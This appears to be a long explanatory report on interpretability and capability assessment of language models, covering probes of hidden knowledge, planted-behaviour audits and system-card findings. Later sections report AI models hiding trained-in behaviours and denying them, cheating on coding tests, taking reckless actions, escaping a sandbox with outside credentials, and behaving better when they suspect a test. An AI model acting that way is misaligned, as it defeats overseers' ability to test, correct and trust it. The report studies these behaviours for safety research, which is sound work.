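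Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be enough if the description is long enough, but argue that people would struggle to talk about houses if they had to describe one each time. A new word gives people a way to refer to a concept while they work out what it is, though Hewitt and colleagues don't claim that the word itself brings understanding.

### What scientists have recovered from networks

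Networks that make scientific predictions are a harder test than chess, because a prediction can be right without anyone learning why. In 2024 Nils Eckstein, Jan Funke and colleagues published a network that predicts, from electron microscope images, which of six chemical messengers a fruit fly synapse releases, something experts usually can't tell by eye. The network was right for 87 percent of single synapses and 94 percent of whole neurons. To find out how, the researchers used another network to alter an image just enough to change the prediction, then compared the two versions. They found subtle differences in the synapses' fine structure, so they recovered at least part of what the network uses.

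Parsa Delavari, Ipek Oruc and colleagues trained a network to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, then looked at which parts of the images affected its answers. They used this to form 14 guesses about how men's and women's eyes differ. Five held up on two new sets of photographs, including that men have longer and more branched blood vessels. The team then taught 26 eye doctors to look for these differences. The doctors performed at chance level before the training and much better after it. The network may use other cues too, but people can now recognise some of the ones it uses.

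Work on protein and DNA models has mostly found concepts biologists already knew. Elana Simon and James Zou trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, Meta's protein sequence model, and found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched known concepts, such as the sites where a protein binds other molecules. Other features looked coherent but matched nothing in the databases. Simon and Zou had a language model describe those, but a fluent description may be wrong. Researchers who examined Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, likewise found features for familiar parts of genes.

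In January 2026 Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente reported that a model for detecting Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood relied heavily on the fragments' lengths. They say nobody had used this signal for the disease before. The concept was familiar, though, because cancer researchers already measured fragment lengths.

AlphaFold has so far given scientists predictions of protein shapes but, according to The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, no explanatory model that a person could learn and reason with. There may not always be such a model to find. The essay also describes an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. The network predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but when the researchers trained it further to work out the forces between them,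 the implied law of gravity was nonsense and changed with the sample of data they examined. The network had apparently learned a patchwork of shortcuts. A feature that nobody can name might be part of such a patchwork rather than a concept that humans lack.

When researchers did recover a pattern, they could describe it in terms people already had, such as the length of a blood vessel. Networks may mostly use patterns that people can describe, or researchers may mainly publish the patterns they can describe. The available cases aren't enough to tell which.

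### A proof that people hadn't found but could follow

People can sometimes understand a discovery that no person had made. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a statement about polynomials that had been open for more than fifteen years. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had shown that, if the conjecture is true, then for nearly all inputs a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data while reading exponentially less of it than an ordinary computer.

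PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains the statement with a dial wired to switches. Each small group of switches adds a fixed amount to the reading when all the switches in it are on. With four switches, the reading might be

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃,

where each x is 1 if that switch is on and 0 if it is off. A switch's influence is the average squared change in the reading when someone flips it. Flipping switch 4 always changes the reading by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping switch 1 changes it by 0.2, but only if switch 2 is on, so its influence is 0.04 / 2 = 0.02. According to the conjecture, if the reading stays between 0 and 1, varies enough and depends only on small groups, then some switch must have a sizeable influence, no matter how many switches there are. An ordinary computer can then predict the reading by checking the most influential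 switches and ignoring the rest.

PSI's system, which used a non-public Anthropic model, produced a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of its run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* ("Proof of an important mathematical conjecture about quantum computers found with the help of AI") identifies the key step as a new inequality, derived from a special way of pairing up inputs. The proof also builds on earlier work by people. Four researchers who had settled a special case in August read the proof and wrote an explanation for other experts. They told PSI that everything comes together "in a rather magical way". When Aaronson wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he had not yet understood the proof, but thought people would very likely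 have found one with some more years.

A month earlier, another proof had seemed much stranger. OpenAI's October manuscripts included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported that Lean had accepted the proof but that apparently no person had understood it yet. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the conjecture for many years and is married to Aaronson, described one construction in it as "some alien craziness". These reactions came the day after the proof was released. Moshkovitz also complained that the paper was horribly written, and got a clearer account of one part by asking an AI model. The early confusion is therefore poor evidence that nobody could ever follow the argument.

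Both proofs use a notation that mathematicians share, and Lean had verified them, so experts knew they were worth the effort of understanding. An unnamed feature has no shared notation and no comparable check. Even the experts who followed PSI's proof learned the mathematics but not how the model came up with the pairing.

### Whether the valuable part is the part nobody can explain

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that language models cannot be completely explained. On Cheng's account, a complete explanation would be a set of human-readable rules that described a model's behaviour on every input. These rules would amount to an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s that applied if-then rules collected from human specialists. But expert systems have turned out to be much weaker than language models. Cheng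 concludes that no set of rules can cover everything a language model does, and that the abilities expert systems lack are the ones rules can't capture.

The argument's weak point is its comparison with expert systems. People wrote the systems that failed, usually by interviewing specialists, and their failure doesn't show that every possible set of rules would fail. A language model's own arithmetic is a set of readable rules, very long but exactly as capable as the model. The argument therefore works only if "human-readable" means something like "short enough for a person to grasp". Its conclusion is then that no short list of rules can do everything a language model does, which is probably true but much less surprising.

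Even if a model is too complicated to explain as a whole, many of its useful parts could have good explanations, as Claude's method of adding 36 and 59 does. A system can also outperform every person even when each of its steps can be explained. Early chess computers beat the world champion with rules that people had written, because they could examine so many positions.

A more careful version of the argument rests on a theorem, cited by Cheng, that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong about some inputs. Good explanations in science usually have this limit too. As The Transmitter points out, Newton's theory predicted the planets' positions barely better than the old system of circles upon circles, but it was a better theory because a single law also covered falling apples and the tides. Hewitt and colleagues add that more detail doesn't always help, since nobody would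 try to explain a network atom by atom.

Cheng accepts that partial explanations are valuable, and says that interpretability should aim to narrow the most dangerous blind spots. The essay also retells the Chinese story of Cook Ding, a butcher whose skill depended on so many things, from the angle of the wrist to the wear on the blade, that an apprentice could learn it only through practice, not from a manual. But if people can learn skills through practice that they can't learn from rules, they may also be able to learn a network's concepts even when nobody can write them down. The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero in roughly this way. On the concept behind the bishop move, one of them solved none of four puzzles before studying AlphaZero's play and two of four afterwards, and the researchers still weren't sure that their description of the concept was right.

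## Whether models hold abilities that tests do not show

A model can fail a test question even when its activations encode the right answer. When researchers asked Gemma 2, an open language model from Google, which company makes the Volvo B58, it usually answered BMW. The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW has an engine with the same name. Yet a probe of Gemma's activations scored "Volvo Buses" above every wrong answer.

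Models often have abilities that tests miss, but this isn't good evidence that they have great unseen abilities. Leading models can state about half of the facts that they store but can't state directly if they reason before answering. Models also often fail to combine facts that they can state separately. When researchers planted rules and behaviours in models and then searched for them, interpretability tools did a little better than good questioning in some cases and worse in others.

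### Ranking a thousand answers

The B58 question comes from *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), which compared the factual knowledge stored in models with the answers they generate. The study used about 1,700 questions on four kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book or which record label a musician is on. It tested versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

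For each question, they collected the model's top answer and another 1,000 answers sampled at random. Another language model marked each one right or wrong. On 64 percent of the questions the reference answer hadn't come up, so the researchers added it to the list. They then scored every answer and calculated how often a right one outscored a wrong one:

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs).

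Three of the scoring methods used only the model's output probabilities. The first was the probability of generating the answer, and the second was that probability adjusted for the answer's length. For the third, the researchers asked the model whether a given answer was correct and recorded the probability that it would say "True". The fourth was a linear probe on the model's activations. They trained it on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer, to tell right answers from wrong ones.

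The B58 question had two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. The table leaves out the length-adjusted score.

| Answer | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
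| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe beat the best output-based score for every model and every kind of fact. On average its K was 40 percent higher, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. On about 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share fell to 7.2 percent when counting only questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1 percent.

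This knowledge is of limited use to the models. Their top answers were right 21.2 percent of the time. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest out of the 1,000 raised that to 23.7 percent. It would have reached 32.0 percent if someone had added the right answer whenever it was missing from the list.

### How much of the gap needs a probe to find

A probe may also detect something other than knowledge of the truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that when a model gives a false answer that it strongly associates with the subject, it uses nearly the same internal steps as when it recalls a fact. This suggests that activations mainly show whether a model is drawing on stored associations. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this problem by having the probe rank many answers to the same question, including tempting wrong ones such as BMW.

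Many claims about hidden knowledge rest on comparing a probe's answers with the model's own. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found that probes picked the right option more often than the models themselves did, in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Other probes on the same models predicted which option the model would choose, often with over 90 percent accuracy. So the activations contained information about both the right answer and the wrong one the model was about to give.

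A gap of that kind can have a mundane cause. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a very small model, Qwen3 0.6B, 1,200 logic problems and asked whether each conclusion followed from the premises. Half of the conclusions did, but the model answered "yes" every time, so it scored exactly 50 percent. Yet a probe on the model's activations, given one valid conclusion and one invalid one, ranked the valid one higher 96 percent of the time.

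The researchers then looked at the model's margin, its score for "yes" minus its score for "no". Suppose the margin is usually about 3.5 for valid conclusions and 2.5 for invalid ones. The model will say "yes" to both because both margins are above zero, but subtracting 3 from every margin would make most of its answers right. The real margins followed a similar pattern. A valid conclusion had a higher margin than an invalid one 89 percent of the time. The researchers used other problems to choose a fixed number, and subtracting it from every margin raised the model's accuracy from 50 to 81 percent without using the activations.

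The probe's advantage over the margin was 7.6 percentage points in this model but only 0.8 in one with 8 billion parameters. The probe found almost nothing on a task that the small model couldn't do, which was working out where an ant ends up after a long series of moves.

This weakens studies that compare a probe only with a model's final answers. It weakens the result of Gekhman and colleagues less, because they had already compared their probe with output probabilities. K depends only on the order of the scores, so a tendency to say "True" too readily to every answer would not change K. Some of the knowledge they found was missing from the output probabilities, at least as they measured them. But nobody has published the same test on a leading model, because it needs access to the activations and thousands of answers per question.

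### Facts that models store but can't recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested what leading models know without examining their internals. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and checked whether a model could complete the original passage when it stopped just before the fact. They also replaced the passage's last sentence with a question. If the model usually got either version right, they counted the fact as stored. They then asked about the fact without the passage, in both directions. A model might know that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, for instance, but be unable to say which famous band played its first gig there.

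GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Without reasoning first, the leading models failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. With reasoning, they failed to recall 11 or 12 percent. In models built to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, but only 5 to 20 percent of those they hadn't stored. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model recall facts it has already stored, since these questions don't require combining several facts.

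Recall was worst for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least visited. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 84.6 percent of the popular ones but only 63.3 percent of the obscure ones. Models also did worse on reversed questions, such as the one about the Boardwalk, unless they could choose from a list of answers. Like the B58 case, this is a gap between recognising an answer and producing it.

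The definitions make the gap between stored and known facts look larger than it would on an ordinary quiz. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but it counts as known only if the model answers all four questions about it correctly. A model that missed 7 percent of the questions in each of the four sets could fail on up to 28 percent of the facts, if each mistake fell on a different fact. Wikipedia is also among the texts developers are most likely to train on, so the 95 to 98 percent figure may not hold for other sources.

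*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests whether a model can complete an answer when given only its first token. For comparison, the researchers also try incorrect first tokens that are equally likely and belong to the same kind of answer. If only the correct token leads to a complete and correct answer, the model probably already contained the fact.

### When two facts don't combine

A model may be able to state a fact without being able to use it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small networks from scratch on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 items and on many combinations of two facts. They kept 2,000 of the facts (5 percent) out of all the combinations, so the networks learned those facts only one at a time.

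The networks learned all the facts and could combine the ordinary ones in ways that were not in the training data. They eventually made progress on combinations that began with one of the 2,000 isolated facts, but when an isolated fact came second, they stayed near chance however long training continued. In the earlier example, such a network could name Mira Holt as the author of *Salt Road* and Leith as Mira Holt's birthplace. But if her birthplace had appeared in training only as an isolated fact, the network couldn't answer where the author of *Salt Road* was born.

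This happens because the network does the two steps in different layers. The lower layers work out that "the author of *Salt Road*" is Mira Holt, and the upper layers then have to find where she was born. But when the network learned her birthplace as a separate fact, the lower layers found "Leith" and the upper layers only had to pass it on to the output, so the upper layers never learned to look it up.

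Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing the network to run its input through the same four layers twice, so that the layers that had learned to look up a birthplace could also do it in the second step. With the same training facts, accuracy on combinations that ended with an isolated fact rose from near chance to 97 percent when the other fact was ordinary, and to 84 percent when both were isolated. On real facts written in ordinary language, accuracy was 79 and 66 percent, respectively.

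A probe could have found both "Mira Holt" and "Leith" in the original network, but the network still failed, which shows that a model can store information without yet being able to use it.

Larger models have similar trouble with newly taught facts. In 2024, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* reported that models as large as GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts learned in extra training, but could succeed when one of the two was a real fact they already knew. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, studied the cause by teaching new facts to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, for example that a person had become a citizen of Japan. The models could state the new facts 97 to 100 percent of the time. But they correctly answered questions that built on those facts, such as who leads that person's country, only about 30 percent of the time, compared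 with about half the time for questions that combined facts from their original training.

The extra training had changed the models' output but not the information they used for the next step. To work out who leads "her country", a model uses its representation of the country in the middle layers, which still encoded the old country. Shi copied the model's own representation of the new country into one of those layers. In one model, this raised accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions from at most 28 percent to about 54 percent. The model could already combine the facts, but it had been using the wrong country.

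The trouble extends beyond new facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models that were given the facts in the prompt: three people's birth years, and three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them. The models were then asked for the birth year of one of the other people, where guessing would have been right a third of the time. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, were right about 50 percent of the time at best, and most of that advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of other text came first.

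These models are small by current standards and were not trained to reason. GPT-6 Astra can answer some questions that chain four or five facts without writing out any steps, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol could chain roughly two or three. Bigger or better-designed networks can evidently learn to combine more of the facts they store.

### Getting more out of the same model

Many of these gaps close without any change to the model. The table shows what happened when researchers changed the conditions of a test.

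| Model and task | What the researchers added | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, logic problems | one fixed correction to its scores | 50% | 81% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, logic problems | four worked examples in the prompt | 50% | 81% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, logic problems | time to reason | 50% | 90% |
| Qwen3 8B, logic problems | the correction, applied directly to its scores | 85% | 94% |
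| Three models, combining new facts | an extra term in the training | about 30% | 62–71% |

Villuri and colleagues found that the worked examples mainly stopped the small model from saying "yes" to everything, rather than teaching it logic. The model's ranking of the conclusions hardly improved. Reasoning improved its performance more than any correction to its scores could, so reasoning probably added some computation as well.

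Qwen3 8B at first scored 85 percent, below Qwen3 4B's 93 percent. In 113 of its 1,200 answers, the 8B model had written neither "yes" nor "no". A tester who looked only at the totals would have concluded that the larger model was worse at logic.

Tools and scaffolds can matter as much, as Starace's comparison of scaffolds showed with Claude Opus 4.7, but they make it harder to tell what the network itself can do. If a model gets a sum right by using a calculator, the calculator did the arithmetic, and the model only had to call it at the right time. That difference hardly matters for judging what someone could do with the system, but it matters a great deal for judging whether the network contains something that interpretability missed.

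Light further training can raise scores too. Shi added a term to the training objective that pulled the model's representation of the phrase "her country" towards its representation of the new country. The training included no questions that combined facts, so the improvement is good evidence that the models could already combine them. But a tester who trains a model to bring out one ability may weaken others. After training without the added term, one model correctly answered only 42 percent of the related questions it had got right before, such as the citizenship of other people. With the term, it correctly answered 66 percent.

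### Planting a rule and looking for it

Nobody has a full list of a model's abilities, so researchers can't say what share of them a tool finds. They can instead plant something in a model and test whether an investigator who doesn't know what it is can find it.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted decision rules in 720 copies of a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. In one scenario, the model was given ten details about a car, such as its year, brand, colour and horsepower, and decided whether to buy it. The rule used between one and four of these details. For example, a rule might be to buy a powerful car only if it is blue and a weak one only if it is red. A third of the models also learned to give honest reasons for their decisions, a third learned to give false reasons based on details that the rule ignored, and the rest had no training in giving reasons.

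The investigator was another language model, GPT-5.1. It was given ten of the model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one extra tool, and proposed a rule the model might be following. GPT-4.1 then used that rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 other cases. Since the models' decisions were "yes" about as often as "no", guessing would have been right about half the time. The table shows the accuracy of these predictions.

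| Extra information for the investigator | Models with no training in reasons | Models with honest reasons | Models with false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

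When the models gave honest reasons, asking them worked best. When they didn't, the only tools that helped were ones that estimate how strongly each detail pushed the decision one way or the other. The best of these, relevance patching, added four or five points. The autoencoder and the logit lens mostly showed which detail the model was processing, which the investigator already knew from the prompt, and gave almost no sign of whether that detail affected the decision.

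No method worked well on complicated rules. With rules that used four details, relevance patching reached 60.8 percent, and the ten examples alone reached 57.2 percent. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent try to improve the investigator. The agent tried 78 variants over about 25 hours and gained only one or two points over relevance patching.

### Planting a behaviour and questioning the model

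Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and behaviours closer to those that worry safety researchers. One version favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. The researchers trained each of 14 behaviours into the model in four ways, which made 56 models, and also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

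The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and in most set-ups had one extra tool. At the end it listed ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran this 16 times for each model in each of 13 set-ups.

The investigator found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of its attempts with chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent. It used another model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as if completing a document rather than answering a user. When the investigator had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with chat alone, and in two thirds of those runs it never used the tool. Most of the gain therefore came from trying more and better prompts.

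Interpretability tools helped with only some models. On the group easiest to investigate, the average success rate rose from 40.2 percent with chat alone to 46.9 percent with an internal tool. On the groups trained more effectively against admitting the behaviour, these tools lowered the investigator's success rate by three to four points. With one tool, which changed the target's activations to make it more honest, success fell to 22.3 percent because the target often admitted to faults it didn't have, which misled the investigator.

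Examining a model's internals clearly helped in some cases. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when someone discussed specific laws. In one model with this behaviour, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed features for regulation and criticism of government, the investigator found it in 8 of 16, but with the best prompting tools the figure was 15.

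The tools sometimes gave the investigator the right information, but it failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder returned a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The investigator was Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger one would probably make better use of such clues. It would probably also write better prompts, so it's unclear whether the tools or prompting would benefit more.

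### Whether planted cases resemble learned abilities

Planted behaviours should in some ways be easier to find than abilities that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of its representations, in ways that are fairly easy to interpret. An ability that developed over trillions of words may be spread much more widely. Zhong and colleagues make a similar argument about their rules, which depended on a few labelled details in the prompt. They expect tools that do poorly on these rules to do worse in a real audit.

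That inference is reasonable for circuit tracing and the other methods only if planted abilities are easier to detect in every respect, and they may not be. Both studies used autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the original Gemma and Llama models, so the autoencoders couldn't include a feature for a rule that a model learned afterwards. An ability from ordinary training would already have been in the model when the autoencoder was trained, so the autoencoder would have had a better chance of representing it.

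There is also direct evidence that models store planted knowledge differently from knowledge learned in their original training. Shi's models combined facts from their original training about half the time, but newly planted ones only 30 percent of the time. In *AuditBench*, the investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted a behaviour. Averaged across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 percent of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. A detection rate measured on one kind of planted case may therefore be a poor predictor for another kind, and a worse one for abilities that nobody planted.

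The planted cases were also mostly habits rather than skills. A model that flatters people will do so in most conversations, so an investigator who chats with it long enough has a good chance of noticing. A skill may never appear unless someone sets the right task. People also chose every planted behaviour and could describe it in a sentence, so none of these tests shows whether a tool could find an ability that nobody has a name for.

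Researchers have used circuit tracing to find abilities that nobody planted, such as Claude's use of an addition feature to work out the year of a journal volume. Circuit tracing might do better on learned abilities than the *Pando* results suggest. But researchers can't calculate a detection rate from these examples without knowing how many abilities the method missed.

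## How far to trust an assessment of capability

Developers have to decide whether to release a model without knowing how many of its abilities they have missed. A score on a fair test shows that the model can do at least that well, but showing that it can't do better takes a separate argument. If researchers then search its activations and find nothing alarming, the result is only as reassuring as their tool's record of finding abilities that models did have.

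### What developers check before a release

Most of what outsiders know about a new model comes from its system card, a document in which the developer describes its tests and their results. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the card that Anthropic published in November for its latest models. The card covers biological weapons, automated AI research, hacking, influence campaigns, resistance to hidden instructions and the welfare of the models.

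Testers first have to make sure they are measuring the right system. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable, the public version, has filters that redirect most biology research and high-risk cybersecurity tasks to older models. Someone who tested only Fable on those subjects would mostly be measuring the older models.

Refusals cause a similar problem, because a model that declines to plan a propaganda campaign may be unable or merely unwilling to do so. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also reported results for a "helpful-only" version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The finished model refused the influence operation tasks, and the helpful-only version was well below the level needed to run such an operation on its own.

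Outside groups test some models before release. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, takes no payment for this work, but the companies it assesses give it free access to their models.

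Anthropic also uses interpretability research, monitoring during training, and reviews of how its own staff use the models. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Analysis of its activations indicated that it represented these actions as transgressive while taking them. That evidence is about the model's behavior, and claims about what it can do still rest mostly on tests.

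### Floors and ceilings

A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability, because reliable success without cheating proves the ability exists. METR rates models by how long a human expert would need for the tasks they can complete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks, so a much stronger model could have got the same result.

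AI systems now score near the maximum on many tests, which leaves little room to measure further gains. On a benchmark where AI systems must reproduce the results of published papers, scores rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

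Showing what a model can't do takes more work than showing what it can. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 problems about planning laboratory experiments. Of the 60 failures, it refused 15, ran out of time on 10 and gave 5 answers in the wrong format. Those 30 failures are very little evidence about its ability, so the testers would have to retry them with a version of the model trained not to refuse, more time and a clearer prompt. For the other 30, they would have to argue that the model was trying and that no better prompt or scaffold would help. They would also have to argue that the 100 problems resemble the ones a real attacker would face.

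METR attempted part of such an argument for OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. It had an AI system read GPT-5's written reasoning for signs that the model was failing on purpose, and concluded that deliberate failure was unlikely. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR expected that extending this approach to stronger models would take considerable work.

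Each part of that argument has a weakness. A model's written reasoning may differ from what it does internally. For example, Claude said it had carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59, but internally it had used a different method. The checklist depends on the developer's honesty and knowledge of its own model. The review of GPT-5's reasoning also found many cases of cheating, so testers have to check successes too before treating a score as a lower bound on capability.

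Interpretability can help raise the minimum capability we can attribute to a model by suggesting tests. As Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a protein's raw sequence, the J-lens listed words for the protein's biological function. A researcher who sees this can ask the model about many other proteins and check its answers. If most are right, those answers, rather than the lens reading, justify raising the minimum.

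### What a clean scan is worth

Using interpretability to lower the upper estimate of a system's capability is harder, because researchers have to draw a conclusion from finding nothing. How much they can conclude depends on three numbers, which are made up in the following example.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its new model has some dangerous ability that no test has shown. The developer has a tool that detects such an ability in 60 percent of models that have one and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of models that don't. The developer scans the new model and finds nothing.

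Out of 1,000 models in this position, 200 have the ability. The tool catches 120 of them and misses 80. Of the 800 models without the ability, 40 set off a false alarm and 760 come out clean. That makes 840 clean scans, and 80 of those models have the ability, which is about 10 percent. In symbols,

P(ability | clean scan) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)],

where p is the probability before the scan, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

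If the tool detects only 25 percent of cases, it misses 150 of the 200 models, and 910 scans come out clean. The probability is 150 / 910, or about 16 percent, so the scan barely changes the developer's estimate. To lower the probability to 1 percent, the tool would have to detect about 96 percent of cases.

A clean scan is weak evidence if the tool often misses capabilities that are present. If nobody has measured the tool's detection rate, the developer can't say how much the scan should change its estimate of the model's capability. Measured detection rates for planted behaviours vary widely with how researchers planted them. People could describe those behaviours in a sentence, so the rates may not apply to capabilities that are harder to describe.

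The detection rate could be much lower for an ability that nobody has named. If a tool flags only 5 percent of models that have the ability, the same as its false-alarm rate, a clean scan leaves the probability that the model has the ability at 20 percent. Adding a second tool helps if it misses different things. If two independent tools each detect 60 percent of cases, two clean scans would lower the probability to about 4 percent. But tools that describe activations in existing words will probably tend to miss the same abilities.

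A detection rate measured on known software flaws may overstate how well a model finds unknown ones. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 published flaws, and it rediscovered 89.6 percent of them, compared with 81.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. A security firm that used Mythos on real code reported that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Nobody knows how many bugs Mythos itself missed in that code, and flaws that people have already found may be easier to spot than the rest.

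### Signs that Claude suspected a test

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.) also describes using the J-lens in safety audits that put Claude in staged situations that might tempt it to misbehave. The lens listed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" as Claude weighed its options, and "panic" when things went wrong, even when Claude's output contained nothing of the kind.

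In some scenarios the lens also listed "fake" or "fictional". When the researchers deleted those representations, Claude could show malicious behaviour it had not shown before. At least part of its good behaviour had apparently depended on treating the situation as invented.

The evidence has limits. "Fictional" also appears when Claude plays a character other than itself, so the word doesn't always mean that Claude suspects a test. Deleting J-lens vectors can disrupt other processing. Still, good conduct in a staged audit is weak evidence of good conduct in real use. A model that recognises a test of ability might try harder or hold back, so its score could rise or fall.

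Anthropic now measures how often a model's awareness of being tested affects its choices. For each audit transcript, an AI investigator with interpretability tools looks for signs that the model represented the situation as a test. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that this awareness shaped a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. These figures are from the November system card, as reported in a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

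The post criticizes Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the results. This makes other improvements hard to interpret. For example, Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2.

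The newest model may have learned to respect the boundary, or it may have become better at recognizing tests. A rise in test awareness from 35 to 43 percent looks too small to explain a fall from 21 to 3.1 percent, although the two sets of figures come from different tests. Anthropic could check by rerunning the sandbox scenarios while suppressing the model's representations of being tested, as researchers did with the audits.

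### METR's look inside Anthropic

Outsiders can't test models that a company hasn't released. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's researchers interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and had unusual access to the company's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from using AI to do the research.

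METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The main public evidence is an index combining many benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). An earlier estimate, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI") explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which finished training between July and October.

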